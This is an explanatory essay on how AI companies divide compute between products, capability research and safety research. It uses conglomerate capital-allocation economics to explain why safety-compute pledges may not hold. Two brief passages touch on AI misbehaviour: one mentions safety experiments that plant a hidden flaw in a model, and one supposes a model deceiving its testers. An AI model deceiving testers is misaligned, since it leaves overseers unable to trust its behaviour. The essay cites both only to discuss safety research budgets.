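# Safety research budgets inside AI companies: how compute is divided and which pledges hold

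## How an AI company divides its compute

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run them on specialised chips and rarely have as many as they want. They can use the same chip to serve paying customers, help train a stronger model, or help test whether a model is safe, so they must choose how to divide their chips among these jobs. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling very capable AI. Others have since proposed minimum shares for safety across the industry. The credibility of such promises depends on how companies make these decisions. Economists have long studied a similar problem, how the head office of a conglomerate divides money among its divisions.

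### What compute is, and why companies run short of it

Compute means the use of AI chips over time. Analysts measure it in chip-hours and adjust for quality, since a new chip does several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts other chips to "H100-equivalents" by comparing their rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. By this measure, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had more than a million. Giving safety research one more percentage point of OpenAI's stock for a full year would take roughly 150 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, close to what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid in 2024, that would cost about $300 million.

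The shortage is partly physical. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. It also names OpenAI and Anthropic as the likeliest cause of a rise of about 30 per cent in chip rental prices in 2026. Growth in new supply has slowed since the surge of 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Chips start running in a data centre perhaps one or two quarters after their sale is recorded, and companies sign for large blocks of capacity much earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a deal for several gigawatts of Google's chips, the first of which it expected to come online in 2027.

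A company could order so many chips that no team ever went without, but it would have to pay for them even if customers failed to appear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). But a company that buys cautiously runs short when demand is strong. Anthropic did run short, and capped what customers could use at peak hours. OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits.

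Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, gives the fullest account of these pressures from inside a company. In the filing, made on 26 October, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one unit can stand in for another. The economist Li Gan quotes this phrase in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Research, model development, customers and Anthropic's own operations all draw on this pool, and according to the filing they have usually wanted more compute than the company had.

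Anthropic has also committed to buying far more compute. Published totals differ, apparently because readers of the filing count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 to $567 billion, and separately describes $125.2 billion of rent on five-year leases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Even the lowest of these totals is more than fifty times Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, which was $8.945 billion according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026).

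Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of this money even if its customers use little, while many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice. The company writes that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to pay the bills. Any team may in principle draw on the pool, but the need to pay these debts favours uses that bring in cash.

### What the chips do

Gan divides a company's compute into three shares: *x* for capability research, *s* for safety research and *i* for customers, with

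*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

Because the shares of compute add up to 100 per cent, an extra percentage point for safety has to come from customers or capability research. Growth in total compute does not change this, because any new compute given to safety could have gone to the other uses instead. Gan assumes a starting split of 50 per cent for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. Real companies also run safeguards and leave some chips idle, which complicates any promise about shares.

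Serving customers requires inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions, write code or carry out a task. Capability research is work meant to make models more powerful. It includes the long runs that train a new model and the many smaller experiments that come before them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, halving a team's compute while keeping its staff the same reduces progress by about 27 per cent. The exponents describe progress in AI software generally and may not hold for safety work. But safety research, meaning work to make models less likely to cause harm, also needs compute because it is largely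 experimental. For example, researchers might train a model with a hidden flaw to see whether their methods can find it. These experiments often need the same chips as inference and capability research.

Safeguards differ from safety research, although companies and their critics easily confuse the two. A safeguard operates while customers are using a model, for instance by screening requests for help with weapons. The compute it uses rises with traffic, much like the compute used to answer requests. It may be worthwhile even if it teaches researchers nothing about making the next model safe. A company that counted safeguards towards a promised share of compute for safety research could meet the promise simply by gaining customers.

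Some capacity is also idle because chips are under repair, between jobs, or held in reserve for the busiest hours of the day. Unused chip-hours can't be saved for later the way unspent money can, so companies try to fill the gaps. Anthropic schedules training around its customers' peak hours, according to a source who spoke to Axios. A company would give up little by offering a safety team the quiet hours, but these are the least dependable part of the supply. An experiment that has to stop whenever customers return may be worth much less than an uninterrupted one that uses the same number of chip-hours.

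Few public figures show how AI companies divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 60 per cent and 40 per cent. Research then took a larger share. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. At OpenAI, the share for research and development seems to have fallen from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Gan. These figures are in dollars and combine safety research with capability research, so a rising research share is not evidence of a rising safety share. Anthropic has begun to publish a finer breakdown in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development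 inside frontier labs*, which puts its safety work at about 6 per cent of research compute in one week of 2026.

### The internal capital market

A division of a conglomerate that wants to expand has to persuade its head office to pay for it, whereas an independent business has to persuade a bank or investors. Economists use the term "internal capital market" for the way a firm's head office divides money or other scarce resources among its units. It is only loosely a market, because head office owns the resources the units compete for and can move them from one unit to another without either's consent. The argument for this arrangement is that head office knows its divisions better than a bank would and can act on that knowledge. The argument against it is that nobody outside the firm checks head office's judgement on each transfer, and the divisions have every reason to slant the information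 they give it.

In an AI company, chips are the capital, the teams for products, capability research and safety are the divisions, and the company's leaders are the head office. Anthropic's phrase about a single pool fits the theory well, since head office only has a choice to make if more than one team can use the resource. Chips also have a market price, so leaders can tell fairly precisely what they give up when they assign chips to a safety team. In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI rented an entire data centre and part of a second site to Anthropic, a direct rival, for what Epoch AI estimates is up to $15 billion a year in total.

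At Google and Meta, the AI laboratory is a unit of a conglomerate. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents capacity to outsiders and also sells Google's own models. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind's work, including running its models for customers, takes slightly less than half of Google's total. A safety team's compute at these companies depends on how much the parent gives the laboratory and how much the laboratory gives the team.

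AI companies can't freely move all of their compute from one use to another. Anthropic warns in its filing, as Gan notes, that it may end up with leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Epoch AI notes that when a cloud provider runs OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on its own machines, the developer may be unable to switch those machines to research. A pledge of a fifth of all the compute a company pays for is therefore larger than a pledge of a fifth of the compute it can freely redirect.

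The comparison with a conglomerate is weakest for the safety team, which earns no revenue of its own. Even a weak division of a conglomerate sells something, so head office can compare its profits with those of other divisions. Some safety work does make models more capable or easier to sell (called spillover), but a team that defended its budget on those grounds would drift towards projects that capability researchers would have funded anyway. The nearest equivalent in a conglomerate is perhaps a central laboratory or a compliance department.

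The output of safety research is also hard to measure. Success is largely the absence of accidents, but a year without accidents may only mean that the models were not yet dangerous. For lack of measurements, Gan assumes in his model that half of all safety learning would continue with no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety. Under these assumptions, doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up safety learning by about a fifth. That estimate may be roughly right, but a head office weighing it against a sales forecast can check the forecast within months but may never be able to check the estimate.

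### Two reasons for underfunding

A company can give safety research too little compute in two different ways, which look alike from outside the company.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would earn $4,000 by using its next thousand chip-hours to serve customers. Using them for safety research would save the company $5,000 in expected lawsuits, repairs and lost trust, and would spare people outside it $20,000 in expected harm. If the company serves the customers anyway, it has misallocated its compute even judged only by its own interests, since it gives up $5,000 to get $4,000. Its leaders may have distrusted an estimate they could not check, or the product team may have argued better. The leaders would want to correct this misallocation if they saw it.

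Now suppose the safety work is worth $1,000 to the company instead of $5,000. Serving customers, worth $4,000, is then the better choice for the company, even though the safety work would do $21,000 of good in all. Most of that good goes to outsiders, and the company does not count it. Economists call such a benefit an externality. Better budgeting will not fix this kind of underfunding and might make it worse, because more careful managers would find and cut any safety spending that did not pay for itself. A fix has to change what the company gains or loses, or give the decision to someone else.

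The line between the two reasons depends on the company's purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. On paper, then, Anthropic should count the $20,000 in its own calculation, and ignoring it would be misallocation. But the legal duty does not specify how much weight each interest should get. The founders will also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions that go to stockholders, so other investors could not easily make the company give outsiders more or less weight. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, investors are buying shares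 on the understanding that Anthropic gives outsiders' interests modest weight.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

A company might try to address either problem by promising safety research a fixed share of compute in advance. The promise is useful only if it is a credible commitment, one the company will still find it best to keep, or be forced to keep, when doing so requires sacrifices.

A promise to reserve compute for safety research is easier to make than to keep, because the benefits come first. When a company announces the promise, researchers who care about safety take jobs there, and regulators and the press think better of it. The company gives up almost nothing at that point, because most of the chips have not arrived. A year later, the chips are running, customers are waiting, a rival is about to release a stronger model, and each hour of compute spent on safety is visibly unavailable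 for other work. Breaking the promise would not undo the benefits already received, so the leaders weigh the loss from breaking it, in resignations, distrust or legal penalties, against the gain from using the chips elsewhere, and keep the promise if the loss is larger. Economists call this pattern time inconsistency. It can occur even when the leaders were sincere and the plan was the best one available when they made it.

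Growth makes a promise to spend a fixed percentage of compute harder to keep. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). At that pace, a constant share costs four times as much after one year and sixteen times as much after two, while the penalty for breaking the promise may not grow at all. That penalty could be small to begin with, since outsiders cannot see how a company uses its chips. Leaders also get frequent chances to reconsider, especially where they set compute budgets quarterly, as at OpenAI.

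When Anthropic signs for years of computing capacity, the supplier has a contract, knows whether it has been paid, and can sue if it has not. A safety team whose chief executive promises it a tenth of the company's chips usually has nothing comparable. It cannot sue its employer for chip-hours, and it would have to complain to the same person who reassigned the chips.

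## Conglomerates that subsidise their weaker divisions

The manager of a division in a conglomerate can't sue head office for capital either. The division's funding depends on what head office wants and how much pressure the manager can apply. Economists disagree about whether head office usually moves money towards the divisions with the best prospects or props up the worst. The second view gained support in the 1990s, when researchers noticed that investors valued the typical conglomerate at less than a matching set of independent firms. Berger and Ofek put the gap at 13 to 15 per cent for 1986 to 1991, according to *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets* (Maksimovic and Phillips, 2006), a survey of the field. Poor allocation of capital was an obvious possible explanation. If it was the right one, a unit that earns no revenue, such as a safety team, might be better protected inside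 a large company than it looks.

### Picking winners

In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997), the economist Jeremy Stein set out the case for trusting head office to allocate capital. In Stein's model, managers enjoy running their projects, and enjoy running good ones more than bad ones, so they have reason to exaggerate their projects' prospects. Investors know this and supply less money than the managers ask for, which leaves good projects underfunded along with bad ones.

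Head office can improve on this because it both monitors the projects and controls them. Unlike a bank, which can refuse a loan but can't move money between borrowers, head office can move money between projects. It has a reason to do this well because it takes a share of the benefits from every project, so it gains when the projects are worth more in total. Stein used the term "winner-picking" for moving resources from units with poor prospects to units with good ones.

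Suppose investors will put up only $10 million for two projects that could each use $10 million. If the projects were independent firms, they might get $5 million each. A head office that can tell which is better would give the better project the full $10 million. Total funding is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from moving $5 million to the better project.

For this to work, head office only has to rank the projects correctly. If it overestimates every oil field by a fifth, it still drills the best ones first, but if it overestimates oil fields and underestimates hotels, it builds too few hotels. Stein concluded that an internal capital market may work better when head office oversees a small and focused set of projects. But head office can gain more from moving money between projects whose fortunes differ widely. An AI company that ranks a safety experiment against a product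 launch can gain a lot from getting the order right, but its errors about the two are unlikely to cancel out.

Drug development is an example of winner-picking in research. Maksimovic and Phillips describe work by Guedj and Scharfstein, who followed 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Firms built around a single project were more likely to push a drug from the first phase of trials into the second, and their drugs then did much worse. The pattern was especially clear among early-stage firms with plenty of cash. Firms with several candidates could move their money when results disappointed. Trial results also gave them a common measure, which safety research mostly lacks.

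### Paying a weak manager in capital

Stein later worked with David Scharfstein on how head office might do the opposite. Economists use the term corporate socialism for the way some firms even out investment, giving weak divisions more and strong ones less than their prospects warrant. A chief executive's selfishness does not easily explain this. Even if she wants to run a large firm, she should also want it to be valuable for its size, and underfunding the best division makes it less valuable. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), Scharfstein and Stein looked for the explanation among the division managers.

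Their model has two divisions, a chief executive and outside investors, and covers two periods. In the first period, each manager splits a fixed amount of time between running the division and building bargaining power. In the main version, managers build that power by polishing their résumés, which includes going to industry conventions, giving needless talks and making themselves known to other employers. In the "scorched earth" version, they make the division hard for a successor to run, for example by keeping its accounts opaque. In the second period, the chief executive divides a fixed investment budget between the divisions and has to persuade both managers to stay, because output falls if either leaves.

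Managers care about their pay, and also about the perks and prestige of running something productive. A manager stays if

*w* + γθ*k*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*).

Here *w* is the cash wage and *I* is the capital the division receives. The function *k* turns capital into output, with diminishing returns, and θ measures how productive the division is. The manager enjoys a small fraction γ of that output as perks and prestige. On the right, *g*(*r*) is the value of the best job the manager could get elsewhere after spending time *r* looking.

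Managers of strong divisions are easy to keep because productive divisions attract plenty of capital anyway, and their managers enjoy the job too much for an outside offer to matter. Managers of weak divisions enjoy the job less, and they lose less by neglecting it because an hour of their effort produces little. They therefore spend more time building bargaining power, and the chief executive has to give them something extra to make them stay.

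So far this explains why weak managers might be overpaid, but not why their divisions would get too much capital. Investors would rather the chief executive settled the matter in cash. But she is their agent, and her interests differ from theirs. In the simplest version of the model she keeps any cash she does not pay out in wages, while she enjoys only a small fraction φ of the firm's output. She therefore maximises

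φθ₁*k*(*I*₁) − *w*₁ + φθ₂*k*(*I*₂) − *w*₂.

Each dollar of wages costs the chief executive a full dollar, while she bears only a few cents of each dollar of lost output. Scharfstein and Stein's argument does not require her to pocket the savings, only to have some reason to hold down wages, such as a bonus tied to profits or shares she plans to sell soon.

Suppose, for example, that the manager of the weak division needs another $300,000 worth of reward to stay, and that the managers and the chief executive each enjoy 5 per cent of the output they control. The chief executive could pay the $300,000 in cash, or she could move capital so that the weak division produces $6 million more and the strong one $8 million less. If she moves the capital, the weak division's manager gains $300,000 in perks and stays. The strong division's manager loses $400,000 but was nowhere near leaving, and stays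 too. Investors lose a net $2 million of output to save $300,000 in cash. The chief executive loses 5 per cent of that $2 million, or $100,000, so she prefers to move the capital.

There is a limit to how far she will go. Moving one more dollar from the strong division (2) to the weak one (1) costs her φ[θ₂*k*′(*I*₂) − θ₁*k*′(*I*₁)], where *k*′ is the slope of *k*, so that θ*k*′ is the output from the last dollar invested. It saves her γθ₁*k*′(*I*₁) in wages. She stops when the two are equal, if not before, which means that

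θ₂*k*′(*I*₂) / θ₁*k*′(*I*₁) ≤ 1 + γ/φ.

If γ and φ are both 5 per cent, the last dollar invested in the strong division can produce twice as much as the last dollar invested in the weak one. If the chief executive cared about output as much as investors do, φ would be 1 and the ratio could not exceed 1.05. In this model, large subsidies occur only when the chief executive has little stake in the firm's value.

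Subsidies also require unequal divisions. If both divisions are weak, both managers are about to leave, and taking capital from one to satisfy the other would only give the first a new grievance. The chief executive therefore pays both in cash and divides the capital efficiently. If both divisions are middling, each manager may build bargaining power only because they expect the other to, which leaves both worse off.

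The conclusion depends on weak managers having the most to gain from outside offers. Scharfstein and Stein accept that a manager in a flourishing industry may attract better offers, and that this would reverse their result if the effect were strong enough. Maksimovic and Phillips object that a chief executive can do more than pay a troublesome manager. She might change the reporting lines, give the manager extra tasks that she can easily check, or sell the division.

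### Evidence from oil companies and conglomerates

Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) used the 1986 oil crash, when prices fell by more than half, to study how trouble in one part of a company affects the rest. It examined about 40 non-oil units belonging to 26 oil companies. The parents cut investment in these units significantly compared with the median for each unit's industry, mostly in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985.

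Lamont took this as evidence that the companies were short of cash, but Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, replied that most of them had plenty. More than half bought back their own shares in 1986, as Maksimovic and Phillips note, and many raised their dividends. Perhaps the fall in oil prices prompted managers to reconsider businesses they had been subsidising. Whatever the reason, the units that had depended on oil profits lost the most when the oil business suffered.

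Shin and Stulz (1996), in *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies*, studied a much larger group, some 3,000 American firms between 1980 and 1992, to see whether a division's investment followed its own cash flow or that of its sibling divisions. In firms with five or more divisions, the smallest division's investment responded about twice as strongly to the rest of the firm's cash flow as to its own. The largest division's investment followed only its own cash flow. In a later version, *Are Internal Capital Markets Efficient?* (Shin and Stulz, 1998), they added that a division with better prospects than its siblings got no more help from their cash than one with worse prospects.

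In 1996, Shin and Stulz favoured "bureaucratic rigidity" as the explanation for this. On this account, each division keeps roughly the same fraction of the budget from year to year, whatever its prospects, so a small division gets more money when the firm does well. This doesn't look like winner-picking, but it isn't quite corporate socialism either, because nobody has to be buying off the division's manager.

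To test for corporate socialism directly, researchers need a measure of each division's prospects. Most use Tobin's *q*, the market value of a firm divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A high *q* suggests that investors expect new investment to be profitable. Divisions have no share price of their own, so researchers use the typical *q* of independent firms in the same industry.

*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) applied this measure to 1979 data on 165 conglomerates. Divisions in manufacturing industries with a high *q* tended to invest less than independent firms in the same industry, and those in industries with a low *q* tended to invest more. This pattern was strongest in small divisions. It was also stronger where top managers owned little of the firm's equity, as one would expect from Scharfstein's model with Stein.

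But the subsidies did not necessarily last. By 1994 only 53 of the 165 firms were still free-standing diversified conglomerates. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to focus on one business, and the other 57 had been acquired or, in two cases, liquidated. The firms that narrowed their business tended to sell their smaller divisions, where the evening-out had been strongest.

*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) offers another explanation for subsidies. In its model, divisions can cooperate on projects that benefit the whole firm, but they bargain afterwards over the proceeds. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), gives the example of Gucci handbags and Gucci perfume, which share a brand name that either division could damage for its own profit. A strong division that expects to give up much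 of its surplus may choose a less productive project whose proceeds it can keep. Head office can discourage this by moving capital to the weaker division, which narrows the gap between them. Ending the subsidy could make the firm worse off, because the strong division may then stop cooperating.

Rajan and colleagues tested the model on 13,947 firm-years from 1980 to 1993. On the whole, conglomerates invested more in divisions with good prospects than in those with poor ones. But the more a firm's divisions differed in size and prospects, the more its capital shifted toward divisions with poor prospects, and the less investors valued the firm. On average, the diversified firms were worth 9.6 per cent less than their independent counterparts, according to the NBER summary, although some traded at a premium.

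### Were the weak divisions really weak?

All of the comparisons that use *q* rely on a number borrowed from independent firms, which may not reflect the division's own prospects. Suppose a conglomerate's drug division has poor prospects while independent drug firms are doing well. If head office sensibly limits investment in the division, it will appear to be underfunding a strong one. Over a large sample, random errors of this kind make investment seem less responsive to prospects than it is. They could make firms appear to practise corporate socialism when they don't.

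Whited (2001), in *Is It Inefficient Investment that Causes the Diversification Discount?*, reran the usual tests with a statistical method that separates true prospects from the noise in the proxy. The difference between conglomerate divisions and independent firms was no longer significant, and neither was the effect of a division's own cash flow or the cash flow of its conglomerate's other divisions. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but it removes much of the support for the early studies.

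Judith Chevalier suspected that firms that join conglomerates were different to begin with. She looked at firms that later merged and found the same evened-out investment before the merger, when neither could have been subsidising the other. The gap in market value may have a similar origin. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf studied 356 mergers and, according to Maksimovic and Phillips, found that much of the apparent loss from diversifying arose because the buyers had bought firms that were already cheap. Belén Villalonga compared 167 cases of diversification with a large control group, adjusted for the kinds of firm that choose to diversify, and found no effect on value. When she used census data to identify each firm's industries, the conglomerates traded at a premium. Studies that follow a division after it leaves its parent give the original finding some support, but firms choose which divisions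 to let go, so those divisions may also have been different to begin with.

Maksimovic and Phillips had census records for individual factories, so they did not need *q*. They measured productivity by comparing what a factory produced with what others in its industry would have produced from the same inputs. Across some 270,000 observations of manufacturing businesses from 1977 to 1992, productive divisions grew faster, particularly when demand in their industry was rising. A division grew more slowly if its parent's other operations were more productive, and more slowly still if demand for their products was booming. Firms would behave this way if they had limited managerial attention and directed it to where it earned the most.

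In recessions the conglomerates cut their peripheral divisions more than productivity alone would justify, which fits neither theory well. Over the 1980s and 1990s these divisions' share of the value added by American manufacturing fell from 27.5 to 23.5 per cent, while the main divisions kept their share. The peripheral divisions seem to have been at a disadvantage simply because they were small and far from the core business.

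Maksimovic and Phillips conclude that conglomerates mostly behave like value maximisers, but they were taking part in the debate they surveyed, and some later work contradicts their conclusion. In *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, Matvos and Seru (2011) used data on American conglomerates from 1980 to 2006 to estimate how far head offices tilt their budgets towards weaker divisions. In a typical firm with two divisions, head office invested as though the weaker division were 12 per cent more productive than it was, and the stronger one 9 per cent less. Because divisions' prospects can be mismeasured, they used changes in the oil price, which affect some industries much more than others and so shift the gap between divisions for reasons outside the firm's control.

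Matvos and Seru assume that head offices prefer their divisions to earn similar profits, and they estimate how strong that preference is without explaining it. They also find that conglomerates have an advantage when banks are under strain and outside money becomes expensive. An independent firm then has to cut back, but a conglomerate can still move money between its divisions. Matvos and Seru calculate that this offset between 16 and 30 per cent of the financial stress of the 2007–2008 crisis. In their simulation of the crisis, conglomerates' investment also followed productivity more closely, as head offices gave up part of their preference for similar profits when money was scarce.

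Some researchers have asked executives how they divide funds. *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2011) found that most companies rely on estimated returns, the reputation of the division's manager, the timing of the cash flows and senior managers' "gut feel". Executives outside the United States gave corporate politics and corporate socialism more weight than Americans did. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2025) surveyed the finance chiefs of 115 firms and found that top managers know about the conflicts of interest and information problems in their divisions. A former chief executive, in a *Commentary on "The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms"* (2025), concluded from the survey that the process is "a lot less analytical than previously thought". *Social Connections and Capital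 Allocation in Multidivisional Firms* (Jandik and Salikhova, 2025) found that investment in large American conglomerates followed growth prospects more closely where division managers were better connected socially.

Some conglomerates probably even out investment across their divisions, but less than the first studies suggested. Most capital seems to go where managers expect it to earn the most.

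### What the theories predict for a safety team

A safety team sells nothing, so by commercial standards it is among the weakest divisions a company can have. If AI companies behaved like the conglomerates in Scharfstein's sample, the team would get more compute than its commercial return could justify. People who worry that safety budgets will erode fear the opposite. But most of the benefit of safety research goes to people outside the company, so a team that investors consider overfunded could still be underfunded from everyone else's point of view.

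AI companies may not subsidise their safety teams in this way. In the Scharfstein and Stein model, head office can take capital from the strong division because its manager is too contented to leave. Capability researchers at an AI company may be more willing to leave, since rivals also want to hire them. If losing chips would make them leave, giving those chips to the safety team would only replace one dissatisfied team with another. A chief executive with a large stake in the company's value would also have less reason to favour a weak unit. Among the divisions Scharfstein studied, small ones got the most help in 1979 but were also the most likely to be sold when their parents disposed of businesses.

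If head office picks winners by commercial return, a safety team can expect to lose compute when another use of the chips, such as a successful new product, becomes more profitable, even if the team has done nothing wrong. The factory evidence from Maksimovic and Phillips shows conglomerates holding back some divisions for this reason. The team may fare no better in bad times, because conglomerates cut their peripheral divisions hard in recessions. If a shortage of chips works like a shortage of outside finance, Matvos and Seru's results suggest that it would also make head office less willing to subsidise weaker divisions. The comparison with conglomerates therefore looks worse for a safety team the better conglomerates are at allocating capital.

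Head office doesn't have to pick winners by revenue, though. A company that considered harm to outsiders could count a safety project as a winner, and its safety budget should then respond to evidence of danger. If researchers discovered that a new model was deceiving its testers, the safety team's compute should rise even if customers never heard about the deception.

In bargaining models, a team's funding depends on how much trouble it can cause. Safety researchers can threaten to leave for a rival, or to embarrass the company by publicly explaining why they left. They may also be the only people who can run the tests a model must pass before release, which gives them some of the power of the "scorched earth" manager without the sabotage. In the Scharfstein and Stein model, corporate socialism results from bargaining, because the managers of weak divisions bargain hardest. In an AI company,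 the commercially weakest unit need not have the most bargaining power. A safety team of famous researchers might be well funded while an equally unprofitable team of unknowns gets almost nothing.

The condition for keeping a manager also implies that a promised share of compute may shrink as the company grows. Suppose a safety researcher cares about experiments and has little use for more cash. Head office then has to offer enough chip-hours to match what the researcher could get elsewhere, and that number does not rise just because the company grows. If the company's total compute rises fourfold while the researcher's outside offers stay the same, head office can keep the researcher with a quarter of the old share. The need to keep the researcher protects the share only if rivals' offers grow as fast as the company's own compute.

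The safety share that Anthropic published for one week of 2026 is compatible with all of these theories, as any single figure would be. It would help to see how the allocation changes after an event that matters under one theory but not another. The table gives each theory's prediction for three such events, assuming nothing else changes.

| Event | Winner-picking by commercial return | Corporate socialism | Bargaining |
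|---|---|---|---|
| Customer demand jumps | The safety share falls, and its chip-hours may fall too | The team gets part of the extra compute, so the share largely holds | Chip-hours hold steady, so the share falls if the company is growing |
| The safety team loses a powerful ally | No change | No change | Chip-hours and share both fall |
| A safety method makes models easier to sell | The share rises | The subsidy shrinks, because the team no longer looks so weak | Little change, unless the method also makes the team harder to replace |

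Losing an ally is the most useful of these events to study, because only the bargaining models predict a cut afterwards. Ilya Sutskever's loss of influence at OpenAI is the obvious case. But people often leave, or lose an argument, because the company has already turned against their work, so a researcher would need to know how many chip-hours the team was getting before the dispute began. They would also need to compare the compute the team requested with what it got, since a team that has lost half its staff may need less.

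Companies would have to record safety research's share of compute by team and by quarter, together with the dates of departures and major releases. Even then, a share that never changed would be hard to interpret. The company might be keeping a promise even when that hurts its other work, or it might just be renewing last year's budget, as Shin and Stulz thought many conglomerates did. In the second case, the share would last only until someone had a reason to reconsider it.

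## Lobbying for budget inside a firm

Managers who expect to gain from a new budget have the most reason to reopen the current one. A manager who wants more chips may spend weeks preparing demonstrations and courting executives, and the managers who might lose those chips then have to spend time defending them. The company loses this working time even if the budget does not change. Economists call the resulting losses influence costs.

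The economist Paul Milgrom argued in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988) that employees lobby because their contracts usually don't compensate them for decisions their employer makes after hiring them, and changing jobs is hard. Someone who moved to another country to run large safety experiments loses a lot if the company reassigns her chips a year later, so she will work to prevent it. Lobbying only makes sense if some executive has discretion over the decision.

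Milgrom and John Roberts (1990), in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, described three losses from lobbying inside a firm. Employees lobby with time and ingenuity they could have spent on their jobs. Head office makes worse decisions, because the people who know most about a project are often the ones who want it funded, and they slant what they report. Rules meant to block lobbying also block some good requests.

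Their example of slanted information is the American military's requests for money. Congress has to rely on the military for the facts and can't separate genuine concerns about security from career ambitions and rivalry between the services. An AI company's leaders have a similar difficulty when a safety team asks for more chips, because the team may be right about the danger and also want to grow.

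Influence costs, unlike the subsidies in Scharfstein and Stein's model, arise even when the chief executive is honest, clever and interested only in the good of the firm.

### Why head office keeps listening

Milgrom and Roberts argue that a manager who promises to ignore all lobbying often can't keep her word. Suppose a firm promises to promote its most productive worker. By the time a vacancy comes up, the work is done, and the firm does better to promote whoever is best qualified for the new job. Workers foresee this and spend time on their credentials that they could have spent on their work.

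The same thing can happen with chips. As Milgrom and Roberts put it, "The authority to intervene inevitably implies the authority to intervene inefficiently." Suppose head office sets the split in January and declares it closed for the year. In June the capability team gets a promising result and needs more compute. Hearing the team out is then best for the company. Everyone could have predicted this in January, so the team has been preparing its case since then.

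In one of their cases, Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and planned to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had been paying its key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive explained that Tenneco had to "ensure internal equity" and apply the same standard of pay to everyone. Within a year Tenneco had lost 34 per cent of Houston's managers and 25 per cent of its exploration staff, and could no longer maintain it as a distinct unit.

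Milgrom and Roberts suspect that Tenneco's executives thought they could safely cut Houston's pay, or that employees in other divisions wanted the same bonuses. A safety team with a protected share of the chips might cause similar resentment among colleagues who have to queue for theirs.

### Rules that ignore useful information

If head office can't promise to ignore lobbying, it may do better to give up some of its discretion. Some universities make each school live on its own revenue, so a dean gains less by complaining that another school is richer. Japanese firms, as Milgrom and Roberts described them, promoted people largely by seniority, which left employees little to lobby for. But a firm that promotes by seniority will sometimes pass over the best candidate, and a university that keeps its schools' finances separate will miss some worthwhile transfers.

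The best economic argument for a fixed safety share is that it would spare both teams a contest every quarter, though the company would give up some useful flexibility. Milgrom thought that limits on discretion made most sense for decisions that matter greatly to the people affected but otherwise matter little to the organisation. The division of compute between safety and capability research does not fit that description well, because a large mistake could be disastrous. Small changes around a sensible split fit it better. If the last thousand chip-hours would do about as much good in either team, the company has little reason to care who gets them, although both teams still want them badly.

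A fixed share of compute does little harm while it is close to the right share, but much more when circumstances change. In an emergency, the safety team may need twice its usual compute for several months, which it couldn't get under a strict rule. In a quiet quarter, the team may have no good experiment ready and run a mediocre one to avoid handing the chips back. People can still lobby over what counts as safety research.

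Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) argue in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in firms with several units, which helps explain why such firms sell units that perform poorly. A safety team that expects head office to dissolve it will put much of its effort into survival. A guaranteed minimum budget would help only if the team believed the guarantee.

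### A conglomerate with money to spare

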